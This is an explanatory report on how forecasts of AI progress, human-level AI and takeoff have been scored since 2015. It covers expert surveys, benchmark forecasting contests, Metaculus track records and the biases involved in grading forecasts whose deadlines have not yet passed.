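# How forecasts of AI takeoff and rapid transformation have fared since 2015, and what record would justify acting on short timelines

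## What was predicted, and how a forecast is scored

Researchers, tournament players, company leaders and economists all forecast what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by what date, and with what effect on the economy and society. Many of them attach probabilities ("a 50% chance by 2040"), which makes it possible to grade their forecasts afterwards. Much of the interest centres on short timelines, the view that AI able to do most human intellectual work will more likely than not arrive within a few years. People who hold that view want governments and companies to do things now that would otherwise wait, so it matters how accurate past forecasts have been.

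This report starts in 2015 because forecasts made since then are easier to score. From the 1950s to the 1970s, pioneers of the field predicted human-level machines within a generation. They were wrong, but they left little that could be scored. Metaculus, a public platform where thousands of people post probabilities, opened in 2015. A year later, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) records. The paper on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), noted that respondents expected many milestones within ten years, which would let later readers check their forecasts, and those ten years have now passed.

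### Four different targets

Test scores are the easiest forecasting target to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers run their AI systems, and a forecaster can predict the best score on a given day. MMLU, a typical benchmark, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. The language model GPT-3 answered about 43% of them correctly in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly in 2023.

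The date of human-level AI is much harder to establish, because people mean different things by it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Surveys of researchers tend to use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use, including some based on ability at tasks and one based on economic effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

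Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In this report, a fast takeoff takes months or a year or two, and a slow one takes longer. Sarma and colleagues contrast two other definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" to mean minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Growth at that pace would still be far faster than any on record.

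Finally there are effects on growth and jobs, which are mostly the business of economists.

A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the next. A high test score may reflect practice on that kind of test, or leaked answers, more than general ability. Human-level AI could arrive early and then improve slowly if hardware or data held it back. Sarma and colleagues describe one view on which a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research from AI far more capable than people. AI could also improve quickly inside a company with little effect on the economy. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the lag for AI may be shorter, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around AI. So a computer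 scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

Skill at forecasting next year's test scores may also fail to carry over to forecasting the arrival of AGI. People develop that skill by practising on questions with quick, clear answers, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI's arrival.

### Scoring a probability

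Weather forecasters had this problem long before anyone forecast AI. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she was not exactly wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the solution that most people still use. Take the stated probability *p*, count the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the gap, and average over all *n* forecasts:

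Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A 20% forecast of the same event scores 0.64, sixteen times as bad. Zero is perfect, and 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong every time. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures run from 0 to 2.)

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself." Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.30, which is worse.

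A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, and random guessing averages 0.33. Metaculus's analysis of its own AI questions showed why 0.25 is too crude a pass mark. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right still scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.16 on questions where the chance is 80% and 0.25 where it is 50%. A mediocre score can therefore come from poor judgement or from hard questions, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

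The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, but the log penalty grows without limit as the stated probability falls towards zero.

Many AI questions ask for a date or a quantity, and forecasts of these are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions (will it happen by 2027? by 2028?) and averages the Brier scores across them. A forecast with most of its probability close to the true answer scores well even if it misses the exact value.

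Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. The same test works for ranges. If she states 90% intervals, such as "between 60% and 85% on this benchmark", the true answer should land inside them about nine times in ten. If it lands inside only half the time, she was overconfident, and if it always does over a long run, her ranges were too wide.

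It takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's 90% intervals are sound. Even if misses are independent, four sound intervals have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Misses in AI forecasts are seldom independent, because a burst of progress that pushes one benchmark past its expected range will probably push the others past theirs. Four misses in a single year are therefore closer to one mistake than to four.

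Calibration is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score partly reflects both calibration and the ability to make that distinction.

### Beating a simple rule

How good a score is depends on what a simple method would have scored on the same questions. Meteorologists call the improvement over such a method "skill", according to the guide by the WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*. In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts had an error of 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance every time would have given an error of 0.42. The forecaster cut that error by a little over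 half.

Without a baseline for comparison, anybody can look good by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past studies that could show whether forecasts ten or more years ahead are any good, and found that most offered no baseline. The two baselines that matter most for AI are "no change", which predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's, and "continue the trend", which extends the recent line. If the best score on a benchmark rose from 40% to 50% over the past year, the first predicts 50% for next year and the second predicts 60%.

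These rules are harder to beat than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that individual participants in its 2022 tournament beat neither rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

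For AI, "no change" is usually a weak baseline, since scores have kept rising. "Continue the trend" is a stronger one, though people can disagree about how to extend the trend, because a straight line and an exponential curve through the same points soon diverge, and a test score cannot exceed 100%. It is still the right baseline for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff, since they are claiming that progress will depart from its past trend. A record of correctly predicting that the trend would continue gives little support to that claim.

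### Forecasts that are not yet due

In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next thirty years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at under 10%. Places that have had no large earthquake can't be counted as successes until the forecast period ends in 2038, so a tally taken today would include apparent misses like Ridgecrest but leave out those places.

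Lehmann (2025) named and measured this bias in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. Whenever he scored the forecasts before the last deadline, even this perfect forecaster appeared to have set the probabilities too low. He also examined 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, 35 of which had deadlines still in the future and had settled early because the event had already happened. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts.

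AI milestones fit this pattern closely. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred milestones a 30% chance of happening by 2040. By 2026 perhaps ten have happened. A journalist who looks only at those ten sees that she gave 30% to events that all happened, and concludes that she underrated AI. The 2022 tournament's question about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly has this problem. It entered the tally in 2025 because AI won gold that year; otherwise it might still be open. Questions about test scores on a fixed date do not have this problem.

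Lehmann suggests counting only questions whose deadline has passed, whichever way they turned out. This discards data, including most of the data in AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on its tournament, it had answers for 38 of the 172 questions, and the next batch was due in 2030. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that others can score the years that have passed.

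Even then, the early part may provide little evidence. If one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, another gave it 1%, and it has not arrived, their Brier scores for that part are 0.01 and 0.0001. The second did better, but this hardly refutes the first, even though the two may disagree completely about 2030.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined predictions on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, and found that forecasters overestimated the chance that events would happen, and did so more the further off the answer was. This is the opposite of the excess caution that a careless tally seems to show in AI forecasters. Rethink Priorities also found few public, scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead.

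### Vague wording

Some of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser collected are easy to check, such as one from 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast is harder to check. It was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines." An admirer of the forecast would count a chess computer as a high-IQ machine and a critic would not, because the wording is too vague to settle the question. Forecasters also tended to leave out how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a very bad one for someone who claimed 90%.

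Tournaments and platforms deal with this by setting a rule beforehand for how each question will be settled, or "resolved". "Has AGI arrived?" is too loose to settle, so question writers replace it with a list of specific feats, which is usually easier to achieve than what they had in mind. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on prediction platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. It also means a question can resolve "yes" while people still disagree about whether AGI is here.

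### The most likely year is not the median

Forecasts of when an event will happen are usually lopsided. The event must come after the forecast is made, but it may be decades away or never happen, so the probabilities bunch up early and leave a long tail. The invented forecast below, made at the end of 2026, has that shape.

| When the milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
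| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2050, or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2027. In the same forecast, the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The headline "expert predicts 2027" gives the mode but omits that the expert sees only a 20% chance of the event happening that year.

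If the predicted event doesn't happen in 2027, the forecast gets a good score of 0.04 for that year. The forecaster's median also moves from 2030 to the start of 2033, even if she learns nothing else, because she has to spread the 20% she gave 2027 over the remaining possibilities. A forecaster whose dates keep slipping by a year or two may therefore be updating correctly, though she may also be making excuses.

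Several newspapers made this mistake with AI 2027, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they compared the group's old most likely year with a newer median and reported the whole gap as a change of mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, did revise his median date for AGI by a little over two years, from 2028 when the scenario came out to the end of 2030 as of January 2026.

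## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. No other survey has tracked AI researchers' expectations for so long. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper on the first round was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

### Who answered, and what they predicted

The surveys go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, and the 2022 survey had 738. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts recruited from six venues instead of two and got 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The December 2024 survey had 1,580.

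The main question is when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), outdoing human workers at every task, if science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others are given a fixed number of years and estimate the chance of HLMI by then.

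*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn thousands of such answers into one date. They fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, combine the curves, and report the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls, and the resulting date can hide a lot of disagreement, since individual answers differ widely.

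| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The first two dates come from Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and the third comes from the journal version of the 2023 paper, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. They put the drop since 2022 at 13 years rather than 12, a small difference from Grace's preliminary figure. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle but gives no HLMI year for the table.

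The forecast date moved two years earlier in the six years to 2022, which included the release of GPT-3, and more than a decade earlier in the next fourteen months, which included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents also brought forward 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones, according to a passage from the paper quoted by IFLScience. Part of the jump was probably researchers catching up with evidence they already had, since GPT-3 had shown in 2020 where language models were heading, although large revisions after surprising news are reasonable.

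Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and got an earlier median answer, 2040. But their version of HLMI was easier to reach, because it only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also remarked that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever one asks. Their own result (27 years) and AI Impacts' 2023 result (24 years) fit that pattern, but the 2016 and 2022 results don't. A vote that Müller and Bostrom reprint from a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary doesn't fit either. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never".

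### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts instead asks some respondents, chosen at random, when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median answer of 100 years in 2016. The combined forecast was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

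This is very hard to reconcile with the HLMI answers. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people and then expect the world to "effectively sit on that for several generations". But both questions are about what machines could do, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily gave contradictory answers. The most likely explanation is that "every job" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers and the obstacles to replacing them, while "every task" stays abstract.

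Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers could also have quoted 2116, which came from a different question in the same survey. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That wide range fairly reflects how little the respondents as a group committed to any particular date.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, checked these forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

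Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for each feat to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't see what a lab could do, so Levermore counted a feat as achieved if an AI system had publicly done it. To allow for the year a lab might need, he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

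He used the median answer at each of the three probabilities and rounded down to the lower probability when a forecast fell between two of them. If the median respondent gave a feat a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. If a feat's forecast was still below 10%, he rounded it up to 10%.

The respondents expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened, by a rougher estimate that allowed for values in between. Levermore judged that ten had, with a 90% interval of seven to fifteen. Respondents had given eight of the milestones an even chance of happening by dates that had since passed, and AI had met four of those.

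The Brier score was 0.21, calculated from the verdicts in Levermore's published table. Another version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives 0.19. Levermore also tested how the respondents would have scored if all their forecasts had been later or earlier. The score worsens to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) if every date is 1.5 times further off, and to 0.29 if every date is 1.5 times closer. Even shifts by a factor of 1.2 make it worse. So as of early 2023 the researchers had the overall pace about right.

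The experts were much less accurate about which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 would happen, and gave each the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore shuffled the experts' forecasts randomly among the milestones and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that they knew something about the order. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, still worse than the experts' score but by less.

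Six milestones arrived when respondents had given them well under an even chance of arriving by then. Most of these involved language or code, such as transcribing speech, writing good Python and answering open-ended questions. The four overdue milestones all involved games or robotics: playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. The forecast total was right because these errors offset each other.

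Levermore describes his verdicts as somewhat subjective, and changing a single one can move the score noticeably. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, he judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks. Someone else could easily have decided that it could, which would have raised the score from 0.21 to 0.24. He also scored only the median forecast for each task. Individual researchers disagreed widely, and a typical one may have done considerably worse than the median.

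He had also found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are good long-term ones.

### The milestones by December 2026

Ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, and 28 of its 32 milestones are past their median date. If those medians were sound, about 14 of the 28 should have happened. Levermore counted ten in 2023, so only four of the remaining 18 would need to have happened since then to reach 14. Those 18 include translating as well as a bilingual person, writing the high-school essay and reading text aloud better than a human, all of which current systems do very well. They also include assembling any Lego set and beating a human in a 5 km race, and it is less obvious whether AI has achieved these. A full recount would probably find that the researchers had predicted somewhat slower progress overall than actually occurred, which was not yet true in 2023.

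The table below lists eight milestones. The outcomes for the first six are Levermore's verdicts from February 2023, so the forecast errors shown are minimums. AI may have reached some milestones well before that date, and any that were overdue by then would be even later when AI reached them.

| Milestone | Survey | Median year | Outcome | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Not met by February 2023 | More than 2 years late |
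| Learn Atari games from 20 minutes of practice | 2016 | 2021 | Not met by February 2023 | More than 1 year late |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | 2016 | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Transcribe speech as well as humans | 2016 | 2026 | Met by February 2023 | At least 3 years early |
| Write good Python code | 2016 | 2026 | Met by February 2023 | At least 3 years early |
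| Generate video from a photograph | 2016 | 2026 | Met by February 2023 | At least 3 years early |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2051 | 2026 at the latest | At least 25 years early |
| Solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026, awaiting formal validation | 28 years early |

The two biggest misses are in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that a mathematics foundation chose in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. The median respondent in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

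Todd reports that in September 2026, less than two years later, AI apparently solved one of the seven problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

Mathematicians had not yet formally validated the Navier–Stokes solution when Todd wrote in October, and doing so could take several years. But even if they found a fatal flaw and AI needed another five years to solve a comparable problem, the survey's forecast date would still be more than two decades too late.

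The table's date for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, is inferred from AI's results on harder problems. Todd reports that by September 2026 AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. AI also solved hundreds of open problems that year, which together with the FrontierMath score implies an ability well beyond what undergraduate contests require.

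These two misses are so large partly because a milestone with a median date in the 2050s can be settled by 2026 only if it comes early, which is the bias Lehmann measured. The probability that respondents gave to a solution by 2026 matters more, but a median doesn't show it. Todd's own forecast gives some idea of what someone more bullish than most expected. He put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%, which earns a Brier score of 0.86 if the Navier–Stokes solution stands. His miss is easier to interpret than the survey's because he attached a probability to a date.

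Researchers had started to revise some of the slower forecasts before events forced them to. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller was 2046. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected it before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

### How far to trust the answers

Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't respond. It invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and roughly 15% took part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will end humanity. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) similarly objected that researchers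 who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but people with different views of AI may still have responded at different rates within each group.

Müller and Bostrom's older poll shows how much it can matter who responds. They got answers from 65% of the people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, which they had helped to organise, but from only 10% of a Greek professional association. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median forecast of 2040, the same as the poll as a whole. Respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050.

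Still, non-response is a poor explanation for the inaccurate forecast on mathematics. If non-respondents were more sceptical of rapid progress, a complete sample would have given a date even later than 2054.

A bigger problem is that many respondents seem not to have thought very hard about their answers. Publishing in AI gives people no particular practice at putting probabilities on dates, and the 2016 medians seem to reflect this. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median was exactly ten years. Thirteen of those had almost the same full forecast, with a 10% chance at five years, 50% at ten and 90% at either fifteen or twenty, whether the task was assembling Lego, transcribing speech or writing a hit song. It is therefore unsurprising that a forecaster who gave every milestone the same probability would have scored about as well.

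The form of the question also changes the answer. In 2016, respondents asked for the date by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. For a top-forty song, asking for a date gave a 50% chance within ten years, while asking for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%. Levermore sampled ten milestones and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three. Panels whose members forecast repeatedly on questions with near deadlines, such as LEAP, get more useful feedback.

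In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, the AI Impacts team wrote that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth" but can be one piece of the puzzle. The surveys are good evidence that researchers' expectations shifted sharply after 2022, and that the field did not anticipate the progress in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because the choice between asking about "tasks" and "occupations" moves the survey's answer by 69 years, far more than the 20 years between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2050.

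## Forecasting tournaments and crowd platforms

People who forecast in tournaments and on crowd platforms regularly put probabilities on events, unlike most of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys. The organisers score these forecasters and sometimes pay them for accuracy. Many of the questions have near deadlines, so a good number have already resolved.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks tested vision. The other two were MMLU and MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems without multiple-choice answers. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts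 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

AI did better than the forecasters' 90% intervals allowed on two of the four tests. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the misses independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

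The forecasters' largest error by far was on MATH. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and they expected it to rise to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, but AI came within two points of it in 2022.

But the size and even the direction of that miss depended on a single day. The 50.3% came from Minerva, and Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The best score before Minerva was about 7%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about MATH in 2022, and their mistake would have shown up a year later. Benchmark scores often jump like this, so one year's result on one test is weak evidence about a forecaster.

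Steinhardt also asked whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job, because the prize money came to only about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. He concluded that progress was surprising even so. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, commented on the post that he would probably have given more weight to high scores if the software had let him combine several ranges into one forecast, as Metaculus does. He added that 50.3% would still very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the range. AI's 2022 score was at about the group's 75th percentile for 2026, meaning that Samotsvety saw only about a one-in-four chance of AI scoring higher than that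 even four years later.

At least some forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022, just after Minerva came out, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Both were close to the middle of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but slightly more bullish, and he judged that the crowd had done slightly better than he had.

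Hypermind's forecasters came last. Their range for MATH contained the result and was narrower than Steinhardt's, but the MMLU score was far outside their range, even though they had a month longer than he did and could have read his forecast. Their median for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the methods of two existing models would already give about 74%.

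A straight line from GPT-3's 43% on MMLU in 2020 through the 67.5% of 2022 reaches about 80% in 2023, closer to the actual score than Hypermind's forecast. The same method fails on MATH, where a line through the 2021 and 2022 scores reaches 94%, far above the actual 69.6%. On MATH, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd seem to have beaten both a forecast of no change and a forecast that the trend would continue, which is a better record than most forecasters in this field can show. Steinhardt notes that two questions are a very small sample.

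Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened, and their effects were roughly what he had estimated. He had forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as being larger, and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. For MMLU, he had correctly expected general improvements to language models to matter more than work aimed at the test.

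The team that achieved the 69.6% result had another method that scored about ten points higher on MATH, but the question's rules excluded it because of its training data. Had it counted, Steinhardt would probably have underestimated progress on MATH instead of slightly overestimating it. A reader who had taken part in the Hypermind contest commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outsiders who forecast benchmark scores are partly guessing what companies have already built.

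### Metaculus and other crowd platforms

Metaculus has a much longer record on AI than Steinhardt's contest, and its questions are more varied. Metaculus (2023) scored its own forecasts on every AI question that had resolved by then, 64 with a yes-or-no answer and 88 with a number or date as the answer. It scored two versions of the crowd's forecast. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

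| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both columns, and "knowing nothing" means forecasting 50%, or spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The extra processing helped on the yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt on the numerical ones. On the numerical questions where the processing did worst, the crowd was already overconfident, and the processing increased that overconfidence.

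Metaculus published this in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which rested on a worse score, 0.237, from a smaller set of questions. The reply is convincing on that point. In a simulation, even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were close to 50/50. But it is easy to outscore a forecaster who knows nothing. If, say, 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", a forecaster who answered 30% to every one would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community. Metaculus did not test its crowd against forecasts of "no change" or "continue the trend".

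The 152 questions also covered topics such as export bans, company funding, new laws and the popularity of research fields, so a good average score doesn't show whether the crowd overestimates or underestimates how fast AI itself improves.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for that kind of bias. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, with prizes, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd's average log score was 0.701, where higher is better and zero is the score for spreading the probability evenly. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, so the crowd did much worse than usual, despite the prizes. Prieto could not tell whether the questions were harder or people put less work into them.

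Overall, the forecasts were not biased high or low. But Prieto's breakdown by question type showed errors in both directions, as in the researchers' forecasts of the 2016 milestones. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers in various branches of machine learning. It perhaps also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

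Prieto doubts that the data are enough to conclude that AI does better than expected on tests and worse than expected in the world. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

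He also found that when the crowd's forecast was too high, it was usually far too high. The true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, whereas with well-calibrated ranges it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25. Accuracy also did not fall as the time until resolution increased, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts one or two years ahead but is not evidence about forecasts ten years ahead.

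An earlier and smaller Metaculus series on AI, from late 2019 and early 2020, did better. A mix of the platform's best users and AI safety experts averaged a score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions, with no sign of bias. This is only weak evidence that a selected group beats an open crowd, because the questions were different.

In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a far larger study in *PNAS*. The researchers analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, covering ten years and twelve subject areas. According to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the probabilities overall matched how often events happened, starting from a quarter of the way through a question's life. But the platforms overestimated the chance of events involving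 technology, military conflict or international relations, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections.

The bias in technology questions is the opposite of the one Prieto and Steinhardt found for benchmarks. Both findings can be true because "technology" covers far more than AI test scores. Many technology questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and companies often miss their deadlines. The study is a good reason to discount a market's optimism about technology in general, but it is weak evidence about whether the market underrates AI.

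### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most ambitious of these exercises. It ran from June 2022 until forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proven records in general forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. In four stages, participants forecast, read each other's reasons, argued and forecast again. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

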